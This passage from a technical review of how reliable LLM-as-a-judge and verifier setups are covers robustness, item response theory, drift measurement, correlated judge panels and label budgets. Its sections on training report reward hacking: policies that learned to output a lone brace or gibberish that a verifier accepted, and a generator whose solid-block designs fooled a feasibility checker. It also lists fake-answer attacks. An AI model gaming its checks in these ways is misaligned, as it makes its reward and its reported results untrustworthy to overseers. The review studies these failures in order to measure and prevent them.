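- Independence is how weakly the errors of several votes are correlated.
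- Auditability is whether the records show how the final verdict came about.

They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges, the more accurate models tended to change fewer verdicts when the order of the responses changed (correlation −0.957). This looks like strong evidence that a more accurate verifier is also more robust.

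Part of the correlation is arithmetic, though. If a judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, so

accuracy over both orders = 1 − (flip rate / 2) − (share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders)

The panel is also small, with only two model families. The weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, was at the top of that range, although it was the most accurate judge on another of the four benchmarks.

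The relationship is less clear in a larger panel of 21 judges. *Reliability without Validity* measured each judge's agreement with people beyond chance and its position bias, which is how far the first response's share of wins departs from half when each pair appears in both orders. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, the rank correlation between better agreement and lower position bias is only 0.15. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-best agreement and the third-largest bias, while GPT-5.4-mini had the worst agreement and one of the smallest biases.

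The correlation rises to 0.61 when the agreement scores come from JudgeBench, whose labels are based on objective correctness, even though the bias scores still come from MT-Bench. This is probably because the judges' agreement scores vary little on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Whether accuracy predicts bias therefore depends on the benchmark used to measure accuracy.

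Accuracy also can't show whether taking a vote would help. If the errors of K votes have a correlation of ρ, the votes are worth roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated calls to a Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, so five calls are worth barely more than one. For the MiniMax judges, ρ was about 0.7, and five calls are worth about 1.3. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together carry about two effective votes.

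Accuracy is an even poorer measure of auditability. When Qwen3-4B debated the stronger judge GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The software also counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for response A and didn't save the raw replies, so nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

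### Consistency before agreement

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate a judge's consistency from its agreement with people. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a response from the way a judge uses its rating scale:

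probability of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The response's underlying quality is θ. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes responses near that threshold. The researchers gave each judge its original prompt and three trivial variants, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but a response's θ is the same across versions.

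Choi and colleagues first give a judge two tests that need no human labels. The spread of estimated quality among responses with the same score must vary by less than about 10% across the prompts, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality must be signal rather than estimation error. If the judge passes both tests, they compare its estimates with those from human ratings to check whether it distinguishes as wide a range of quality as people do and whether its estimates are distributed the same way.

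On TopicalChat, a set of conversations, only two of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion met both requirements of the first stage. Results for a single judge also varied by criterion. GPT-4o passed when it rated the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries, but failed when it rated their coherence. Four prompts are too few to estimate variation precisely, so some of these failures may be noise. The method compares a judge with people only after the judge has passed the first stage, so it isn't designed to show whether agreement with people would have predicted consistency.

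### Accuracy and exploitation in training

The most direct evidence comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which measured accuracy, resistance to attack and the outcome of training for some of the same verifiers. GPT-4o provided the reference labels for 8,000 responses to maths problems, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample.

About 99% or more of the answers that three rule-based checkers accepted were right. The checkers were less good at recognising correct answers. The average false-reject rate of 14% mentioned earlier matches only the simplest of the three, and the other two had rates of 7% and 8%. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

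To recover some of these answers, the researchers built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. This can remove false rejects but also add false accepts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the maths dataset DeepScaleR with several versions of the hybrid. They also gave each language model 13 kinds of fake answer, such as a lone bracket, random characters or a claim that the answer is correct, and counted how often it accepted them.

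| Language model added to the rules | Correct answers rejected by the hybrid | Fake answers accepted | Best average score after training | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | not tested | 55.0 | No |
| Untrained 1.5B reasoning model | 3.2% | 12.3% | 57.3 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 2.7% | 18.8% | 55.6 | From about step 450 |
| general-verifier | 1.3% | 7.7% | 57.0 | No |
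| xVerify-3B | 2.3% | 0.4% | not reported | No |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model more accurate. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the policy learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. The training reward then rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell steeply. The same verifier failed on a second maths dataset and on science questions. In the science run, the policy's best test score was 35.9%, below its 36.4% before training.

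The more accurate verifier of the two did worse here, but this is only one pair of models. They also aren't perfectly matched, because only the fine-tuned model was given the original question. A team that chose the most accurate verifier in the table would have picked general-verifier and avoided this problem.

The attack results cover more models, and ten of the language models have both accuracy and attack figures. Across these ten, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct answers recognised, has a rank correlation of −0.42 with the share of fake answers accepted, so the more accurate models were somewhat harder to fool. The correlation shrinks to −0.05 without the two xVerify models, which were the hardest to fool and accepted only 0.1% and 0.4% of the fake answers. Even models of nearly equal accuracy can differ a lot in how easily they are fooled. Qwen2.5-1.5B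 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B both recognised 54% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, and 66% and 67% of their acceptances were right, but Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 6.2% of the fake answers and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 23.7%.

### Why xVerify resisted

*From Accuracy to Robustness* attributes this resistance to xVerify being a discriminative verifier, which outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". The other models are generative and write out their reasoning first, which gives a fake answer more opportunity to mislead them. With xVerify-3B in the hybrid, the average training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run.

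The explanation is plausible, but other differences could also account for the result. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the *xVerify* models on about 43,000 responses and used more than 1,000 patterns to vary how the final answer appeared. That variety may have taught the models to ignore presentation. Also, only one training run used xVerify, and its last reported measurement, at step 550, came just 100 steps after the point at which the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned verifier.

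A verifier that was more accurate offline brought only a modest gain in training. Chen and colleagues report 97.1% accuracy for xVerify-3B and 65.9% for Math-Verify, though much of this gap comes from question types that Math-Verify isn't built for. On maths alone, xVerify-3B scores 95.7% and Math-Verify 86.7%. The policy trained with a hybrid of rules and xVerify scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. The policy scored 20.4% when the hybrid used the untrained model instead, and 15.3% when trained with the rules alone. The two hybrid scores are close partly because the rules decide most cases, so both hybrids rejected nearly the same share of correct answers.

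### When accuracy does predict the outcome

Yan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with five verifiers. The model improved substantially with the two most accurate, which had scored 92.0% and 94.8% on the standard set. The other three had scored 61.0%, 67.0% and 81.1%, and they warn that weak verifiers like these "may even degrade" the model being trained. They tested no verifier between 81% and 92%, so the results don't show where a safe threshold lies. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which also compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers, finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

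These results support choosing verifiers by accuracy when the differences are large, but they also suggest that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so even the weakest of the five verifiers had a J of 0.22. At a positive J, random errors should only have slowed learning. If a policy got worse, either the verifier's errors were not random or J was much lower on the policy's own outputs.

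### What would settle the question

A single attack test isn't a reliable guide either. The verifier accepted gibberish about half as often after fine-tuning as before (10.6% against 20.8%), yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used against it. The attack test also drew on those two tricks, so the exploited verifier's high score didn't independently predict the exploitation. Scores depend heavily on the attacks and prompts used. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the fake answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, but Gupta and Joshi cite an average of 66.8% for the same model in a study that used single symbols and stock opening phrases.

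To find out how much robustness tests add to accuracy as a predictor, researchers would need accuracy, robustness and a later outcome, such as the false-accept rate at the end of training, for many verifiers. They could predict the outcome from accuracy alone, add the robustness score, and see how much the prediction improves for verifiers left out of the fit. They would have to choose the attacks before training starts and repeat each training run. They should also compare only verifiers that people might realistically use, because a few very weak verifiers can create a high correlation that disappears among the good ones, as in the VerifyBench scores.

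A study would need about 30 verifiers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly strong link between robustness and the outcome (a correlation of 0.5 after controlling for accuracy). Each training run in *From Accuracy to Robustness* took about three days on 32 GPUs, so one such run per verifier would use about 69,000 GPU-hours. Smaller policies or best-of-N selection would use much less compute. Published results could supply some of the data. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends that anyone who uses a language-model judge report how much its results change under different prompts and deliberate attacks.

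## When do drift measurements mislead?

Measured reliability can fall even when the verifier hasn't got worse. Repeated testing can produce false alarms, and an audit limited to outputs that one judge flagged can make other judges look worse than they are. A less obvious cause is improvement in the generator. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this alone can make a perfect verifier seem to decay, and that retraining the verifier in response can damage it.

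### How a better generator makes a checker look worse

Suppose an output succeeds only if it meets two requirements, F and M, and a team's checker scores outputs on F alone. The team has labels for overall success but not for F, so it measures the checker's AUC against overall success on the generator's latest outputs.

AUC compares successes with failures, and some failures violate F while others satisfy F and violate only M. Let q be the share of failures that satisfy F. Then

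AUC = (1 − q) × own-failure AUC + q × cross AUC

The own-failure AUC is the chance that the checker scores a random success above a random output that violates F, which is the checker's job. The cross AUC is the chance that it scores a random success above a random output that satisfies F but violates M. A perfect F-checker gives the same score to everything that satisfies F, so its own-failure AUC is 1, its cross AUC is 0.5 (ties count as half), and

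AUC = 1 − q/2

This is 0.90 when q is 0.2 and 0.515 when q is 0.97. The table shows how training could cause such a change, assuming the generator meets the two requirements independently.

| Generator | Satisfies F | Satisfies M | Succeeds | q | AUC of a perfect F-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 12% | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Better at F | 98% | 30% | 29% | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Better at M | 40% | 90% | 36% | 0.06 | 0.97 |

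Input shift makes the perfect checker seem to become useless when the generator masters F, and seem to improve when the generator improves at M instead.

### What a single AUC can hide

A team that knows only the AUC and q can't work out the own-failure AUC, because the cross AUC could be anything from 0 to 1. The own-failure AUC must lie between (AUC − q)/(1 − q) and AUC/(1 − q), with any limit below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. With an AUC of 0.75 and a q of 0.6, it could be anywhere from 0.375, which is worse than chance, to 1. If q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC, every value from 0 to 1 is possible.

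The extremes are often implausible. In this example, an own-failure AUC of 0.375 would require the F-checker to detect violations of M perfectly. If the team had good reason to think the cross AUC was between 0.45 and 0.6, they could conclude that the own-failure AUC was at least 0.975. But with an AUC of 0.515 and a q of 0.97, even that assumption would leave every own-failure AUC possible.

### Rocket engines and boxed answers

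Cieślak and Łubiński observed this effect in two tasks. In one, a language model designed small rocket engines. F required a design to be feasible, meaning it could be 3D-printed and would fit the available space, and M required it to have the right mass. In the other, a model answered school maths problems from GSM8K. F required the final answer to be in a box, and M required it to be correct. They trained both models on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring outputs.

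| | Engines, before training | Engines, after | Maths, before training | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that succeed | 3% | 13% | 30% | 65% |
| Outputs that satisfy F | 26% | 87% | 42% | 98% |
| q | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Learned checker, AUC | 0.802 | 0.532 | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Learned checker, own-failure AUC | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Perfect checker, AUC | 0.833 | 0.515 | 0.922 | 0.519 |

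The learned checkers still detected violations of F very well, although their AUCs fell almost to chance. The engine checker's AUC fell by 0.27. Based on the averages in the table, the change in q alone would have lowered it by 0.29, and small changes in how the checker ranked designs raised it by 0.02.

A changing mix of failures does no harm if the checker detects each kind equally well. A feasible design must be printable and small enough. Training raised the share of infeasible designs that were printable but too large from 8% or less to as much as 93%, yet the checker's AUC for feasibility stayed between 0.94 and 0.99.

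A low AUC can also indicate a real problem. When Cieślak and Łubiński trained a different kind of engine generator directly against the checker, it learned to produce solid blocks. The checker gave these designs a 0.9999 probability of being feasible, but only 1.8% were. A team that saw only the AUC couldn't tell this case from the harmless one.

### When the measurement prefers the worse checker

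Teams also use AUC to choose between checkers. On the trained model's engine designs, the learned checker had an own-failure AUC of 0.966 and a cross AUC of 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for the perfect one. The perfect checker gains (1 − q) × 0.034 from its better own-failure AUC, and the learned checker gains q × 0.019 from its better cross AUC. These are equal when

q = 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64

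Above that point, the learned checker scores higher than the perfect checker. At the observed q of 0.97, their scores were 0.532 and 0.515. This didn't happen in the maths task, because the learned checker's cross AUC was below 0.5, which made it worse than the perfect checker in both respects.

More generally, a score that predicts overall success has the highest possible AUC. It ranks successes above every violation of F and also uses any available information about M. A team that keeps choosing the checker with the highest AUC will therefore tend to replace its F-checker with a predictor of success. That might be fine if the team needs only one score, but not if it relies on the checker to enforce F.

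Cieślak and Łubiński found a larger reversal in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with emotions. F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude. A simple word-based classifier separated comments that satisfied F from those that didn't, regardless of M, with a direct AUC of 0.679. Adding the score of a gratitude classifier lowered the direct AUC to 0.570 but raised the AUC against overall success from 0.442 to 0.681. The original classifier probably scored below chance against overall success because grateful comments seem even less annoyed than ordinary ones, so it ranked them above the successes.

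This example shows that a large reversal is possible, but not that it's common. Cieślak and Łubiński picked gratitude after searching for a pair of emotions with a high q. With disapproval in place of gratitude, the two scores differed by only 0.006, which could be chance. People wrote all the comments, so no generator was improving. Also, few teams would want comments that are neither annoyed nor grateful.

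### Retraining can damage a working checker

A team that sees the AUC fall may retrain the checker on the generator's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this in a task where language models configured programs to find heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. Each program had to stay within a device's limits on delay, computation and memory (requirement F) and find the heartbeats accurately (requirement M). The original checkers perfectly separated programs that satisfied F from those that violated it.

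Training the generators had removed many of the examples a checker needs. Among the sets of 16 outputs that contained both successes and failures, the share with no violation of F rose from 13% to 100% for a Llama model and from 36% to 64–72% for a Phi model. The researchers retrained two types of checker on these outputs, using labels for overall success, labels for F, or labels for F with an equal number of the original generator's outputs mixed in. The table gives the direct AUC on the original generator's outputs, for recordings of people whose data was not used in the retraining.

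| Generator and checker | Before retraining | Success labels | F labels | F labels and original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neural network | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.567 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Phi, neural network | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Phi, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.519 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Success labels damaged every checker because they trained it to reject programs that satisfy F but violate M. Labels for F prevented nearly all of the damage in three of the four cases. The exception was the boosted-tree checker for Llama, probably because Llama's new outputs contained too few violations of F. Mixing in the original outputs restored examples of those violations and prevented the damage in all four cases.

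Retraining on success labels didn't even reliably raise the AUC against overall success, the measure that had prompted it. That AUC rose in two cases and fell in the other two, although Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted a clear rise for both Phi checkers. They also calculated that a team that retrained on success labels whenever this AUC fell by at least 0.05 would have retrained all four checkers needlessly. When the checkers then helped to select one program from each set of 16, the share of selected programs that broke the device's limits would have risen from 14.8% to 17.9% on average, and the share that succeeded would have fallen from 53.0% to 49.1%. The practical harm was smaller than the fall in direct AUC might suggest, and most of the violations were unavoidable because some sets contained no program within the limits.

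The checkers were small and were tested on a single benchmark, and F was a rule that ordinary software can check exactly. Nobody has yet shown the same damage in a large language-model verifier.

### Keeping the verifier's own failures

The simplest fix is to measure the checker against labels for F, on a set that still contains violations of F. New violations take more labelling to find as the generator improves. To find 50 of them by labelling random failures, a team would need to label about 63 failures when q is 0.2 and about 1,700 when q is 0.97. If the generator no longer violates F at all, its failures will contain no violations to find, so the team should save violations from earlier generators.

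Cieślak and Łubiński also propose mixing stored failures in two known proportions, q₁ and q₂, and measuring the AUC on each mixture, A₁ and A₂. Then

own-failure AUC = (q₂A₁ − q₁A₂) / (q₂ − q₁)

For example, if the AUC is 0.864 at q = 0.2 and 0.606 at q = 0.8, the own-failure AUC is 0.95. But anyone who builds these mixtures must already know which failures violate F, and could usually calculate the own-failure AUC from those failures directly. Two versions of the generator that happen to have different values of q can replace the mixtures only if the checker ranks both versions' outputs equally well, which isn't guaranteed. For one engine generator, the own-failure AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on requests outside the usual range.

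Retraining also needs these saved failures, because adding random data helps much less. When Cieślak and Łubiński trained the annoyance classifier with only eight annoyed comments, its direct AUC was 0.545. Adding 80 random comments raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606. With all 303 annoyed comments, it was 0.679.

The problem arises only if a team scores a checker for one requirement against overall success and the mix of failures changes. Retraining causes harm only if the team then acts on the result. A fixed anchor set avoids the false signal because its mix of failures never changes. The parts of this cycle of measuring and retraining are in use, though Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any existing system runs the whole cycle. They cite a system that trains models against lists of grading criteria, in which 17% to 26% of the criteria were saturated,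 meaning the model's outputs almost always met them.

### When judges supply the reference labels

The reference labels can also mislead. To save on human labelling, a team might check its verifier against a panel of language-model judges, assuming that different models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had answers from 100 people, and Kohli used the most common one as the reference.

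The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier for correlated votes, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

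Part of the correlation could come from debatable reference labels, because judges that reject the same questionable human answer are all counted as wrong. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing more varied models didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

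*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labels in online shopping, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members, whereas Kohli's was about as accurate as its best member on the main task (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on three others. A panel may still be a reasonable choice, because a team can't know which judge is best without trusted labels.

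Errors that a verifier shares with the panel used to check it can create apparent drift. Suppose a panel gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 9% of items, and a verifier is wrong on 10%, including all the items that the panel gets wrong. The two disagree on only 1% of items, so the verifier appears to be 99% accurate. If the team replaces it with a verifier that is also wrong on 10% of items, but independently of the panel, the disagreement rises to about 17%. Measured accuracy falls from 99% to about 83%, although true accuracy is 90% both times. A team relying on the panel would probably go back to the old verifier, even though the panel misses most of its mistakes.

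Adding another model to check the panel may not help. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that shared preferences, such as valuing fluency over accuracy, can grow stronger with each level of checking.

### When people change their minds

Human labels avoid this circularity, but people's standards can change while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often discovered their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

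Two developers first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Others became unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike". Some went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those two grades would have scored well on a test of consistency, even though they no longer matched the developer's opinion.

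The outputs prompted many of these changes, so a new generator can lead people to change their standard. If that generator also introduces problems the old rubric didn't cover, the team can't cleanly separate standard shift from input shift. The study was small, with one main task and at most 40 minutes of grading per person, and it didn't measure how many verdicts would change. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but they didn't test this.

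Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured changes in human ratings more directly. They asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both rounds without telling the raters. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so despite its title, the study doesn't firmly establish a general shift towards leniency. The results show more clearly that individual ratings were noisy. One person's rating of the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The raters' relative weighting of criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

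Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language-model evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select AI-generated ideas for the second. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first round, but the repeated idea's score rose by even more. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the whole 0.29-point gain could still be real. Correcting for drift with a single repeated item per person removes a possible bias but adds the noise in that item's ratings to the result.

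## How would a team run these measurements?

Suppose a team uses a language-model judge to grade written answers and a test suite to grade code, and the same generator writes both. One seven-step programme can cover both verifiers. The costs in the table are based on three minutes of a person's time to label each output and $0.00156 per judge call. *Who Drifted* gives that price for a call that reads about 600 tokens and writes about 30, so a judge that reasons at length would cost more. Running a test suite takes computing time, which varies widely between projects.

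| Step | When | Cost | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record versions and prompts | Every call | Storage | Changes to anything in the log | Changes behind a fixed name |
| 2. Measure self-agreement | Monthly | 1,000 calls, $1.56 | Random variation | Errors that repeat every time |
| 3. Rescore anchors | Weekly | 10 hours once, then $0.31 a week | Changes in the verifier | Failures on new kinds of output |
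| 4. Label fresh outputs by slice | Quarterly | 1,000 labels, 50 hours | Input shift | Problems in small slices |
| 5. Run perturbation tests | After any change to the verifier | 4,000 calls, $6.24, and 10 hours to check edits | Brittleness under the chosen edits | Edits that nobody listed |
| 6. Compare with a trusted score under selection | Before training, and for each new generator | 12,800 calls, $20, and up to 30 hours | Errors that selection amplifies | Tricks that only training finds |
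| 7. Fix the triggers | After a pilot, before routine use | A few hours | Nothing by itself | Results that nobody planned for |

In the first quarter, the team would spend about $35 on judge calls and 100 hours on labelling. Human time is by far the largest cost, so it is useful to work out how many labels each question needs.

### Versions and self-agreement

For the judge, the record should include the prompt, the settings, the code that parses the reply and the model name. Zhu and Zhang recommend logging the model name returned with each response as well as the one requested, because a provider can point an undated name at a new model. Only a team that runs the model itself can record the weights, software and hardware together. For the test suite, the record should include the version of the tests, the library versions and the time limit.

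The team also needs to test whether settings work as documented. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider's documentation was wrong about how the provider handled a setting. In one, a model's reply was 39 times the documented hard limit on length.

To measure the judge's noise floor, the team can send it 200 items five times each. This is cheap, as Zhu and Zhang's pilot cost 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar. The team should also rerun the test suite on unchanged patches. If a verdict changes, one of the tests is unreliable and needs repair.

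### How many labels?

The anchor set should contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad outputs from every slice that matters, along with saved failures from earlier generators. For the test suite, the anchors are patches known to be right or wrong. Zhang and Yang estimate that diagnosing a change in a healthy judge takes at least about 24 anchors, which must include clean, flawed and typical items. Measuring an error rate takes many more.

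If the true rate is r and the team wants a 95% margin of error of e, it needs about

1.96² × r(1 − r) / e²

labelled items. For a false-accept rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. All 456 must be bad outputs, because good ones carry no information about false accepts. If 30% of the generator's outputs are bad, the team has to label about 1,520 outputs to find them, which takes 76 hours. Doing this for each of ten slices would take ten times as long. With 100 bad outputs per slice, the margin is about 4.3 points, which is enough to find a slice where the verifier fails badly.

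The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a checker's errors on several answers to the same problem usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one problem. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, eight such answers count as only 1.7 independent ones, so a team that labelled eight per problem would need about 2,150 bad outputs instead of 456. Labelling one answer per problem avoids this correlation.

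Showing that a false-accept rate is very low takes a large sample. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false accepts among 3,000 bad outputs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none in 3,000 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, while seeing none in 100 shows only that it is below about 3%.

A team can save labels by sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately. Suppose the verifier accepts 7,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 500 from each group. They find 21 bad outputs among the accepted ones and 59 good outputs among the rejected ones. Scaling up gives these estimates:

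| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,706 | 294 |
| Rejected | 354 | 2,646 |

The false-accept rate is 294 / 2,940, or 10.0%, with a margin of 3.8 points. The false-reject rate is 354 / 7,060, or 5.0%, with a margin of 1.1 points. The table also shows that 70.6% of all outputs are good, with a margin of 1.5 points. Labelling 1,000 outputs at random would have given a margin of 2.8 points. The team must sample both accepted and rejected outputs, because labels for accepted outputs alone give precision but neither error rate.

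Between these audits, a team could look for disagreement between judges. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends running at least two different models on the same outputs, partly to spot deterioration without immediate human review. This early warning takes little effort, but it can't detect mistakes that both models make.

### Testing edits and selection

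For the perturbation tests, the team can make ten edited versions of each of 200 labelled items and compare the judge's worst-case accuracy on the edited versions with its worst-case accuracy on ten identical copies of each item. For the test suite, the equivalent is to run it on other correct solutions, which should pass, and on mutants, which should fail.

For the selection test, the generator writes 64 candidates for each of 200 problems. People grade the first candidate, the verifier's choice from the first eight and its choice from all 64, without knowing which is which. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, its choice is a random accepted candidate. If the verifier's score rises with the number of candidates while the human score falls, selection is favoring candidates that the verifier overrates. For code, a much larger set of tests can do most of the grading, and people can review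 the patches on which it disagrees with the verifier's tests.

The selection test detects only large effects. If, on 30% of the problems, choosing from 64 candidates instead of one changes whether the choice is correct, the change in the human score has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. To detect a change half as large, the team would need four times as many problems.

### Fixing the triggers in advance

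A team should decide what counts as a bad result before seeing the results, because otherwise it can explain almost any of them away. Zhu and Zhang recommend running a pilot, then simulating the proposed threshold. The team should adopt the threshold only if a healthy verifier would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%.

Suppose a healthy verifier has a false-accept rate of 5% and a degraded one has a rate of 10%. With 200 bad outputs, the team would expect 10 false accepts from the healthy verifier and 20 from the degraded one. If the alarm threshold is 15 or more, a healthy verifier triggers a false alarm about 8% of the time and a degraded one goes undetected about 9% of the time, so the plan just meets the standard. With only 50 bad outputs and a threshold of five, the false-alarm rate is about 10%, but a degraded verifier goes undetected 43% of the time. No other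 threshold would meet both requirements with 50 outputs.

Even an 8% false-alarm rate gives a 28% chance of at least one false alarm in four quarterly audits. The first response should therefore be cheap and reversible, such as labelling a second sample. A team might adopt a plan like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Anchor verdicts change by more than the noise floor | Stop comparing new scores with old ones, and rerun the old version if possible |
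| At least 15 false accepts among 200 fresh bad outputs | Label another 200, and correct recent pass rates if the rise is real |
| An edit flips more verdicts than the agreed limit | Repair the prompt or the parsing, then repeat the test |
| The trusted score falls as candidates are added | Use fewer candidates, and don't train against this verifier |

If anchor scores arrive continuously, a team can use the betting alarm described earlier, because its threshold allows for repeated checking. Running the full monitor in *Who Drifted* costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. At 100,000 outputs a month, that is about $100 instead of $156.

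### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team knows its verifier's error rates, it can correct the pass rates it reports. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, g the share that are really good, and a and b the false-accept and false-reject rates. The accepted outputs are the good ones that the verifier doesn't reject plus the bad ones it wrongly accepts:

p = g(1 − b) + (1 − g)a = a + Jg

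Solving for g gives

corrected pass rate = (p − a) / J

With an observed pass rate of 70%, 10% false accepts and 5% false rejects, J is 0.85 and the corrected rate is 0.60 / 0.85, or 70.6%. The raw rate is nearly right here because the two kinds of error almost cancel. If the false-accept rate then rises to 20% while the observed pass rate stays at 70%, the corrected rate falls to 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. A chart of the raw pass rate would not show that the generator had become almost four points worse.

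Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in the error rates. If the verifier judges n outputs, and people have labelled m₀ bad and m₁ good outputs to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + g² b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

In the 70% example, suppose n is 10,000 and people have labelled 100 bad and 100 good outputs. The margin is then about 4.2 points. Ignoring the errors and counting only the 10,000 verdicts would give a margin of 0.9 points. Even with unlimited verdicts, the margin would still be 4.1 points. To reduce it further, the team needs more labels or a verifier with a higher J, since dividing by J magnifies every other source of error.

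Labels of the two kinds aren't equally useful. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to estimate the error rates, followed by m₀ and m₁ in the ratio

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(a/b)

In the example, this means about 75 bad and 125 good outputs, which reduces the margin only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.1 points.

The number of labels needed can vary a lot. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of outputs and has a false-accept rate of 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below that. If the same judge passed 50% of outputs, an interval that narrow would take nearly 900 labels.

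### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered estimation uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's pass rate on all the outputs. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. People label a random 200 of them and pass 72%, while the judge passes 71% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate was one point too low on the sample, so the estimate for all the outputs is 70% plus one point, or 71%. The team could instead ignore the judge and report 72%, the share of the 200 that people passed.

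Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the corrected pass rate with a refined version of this method called PPI++:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

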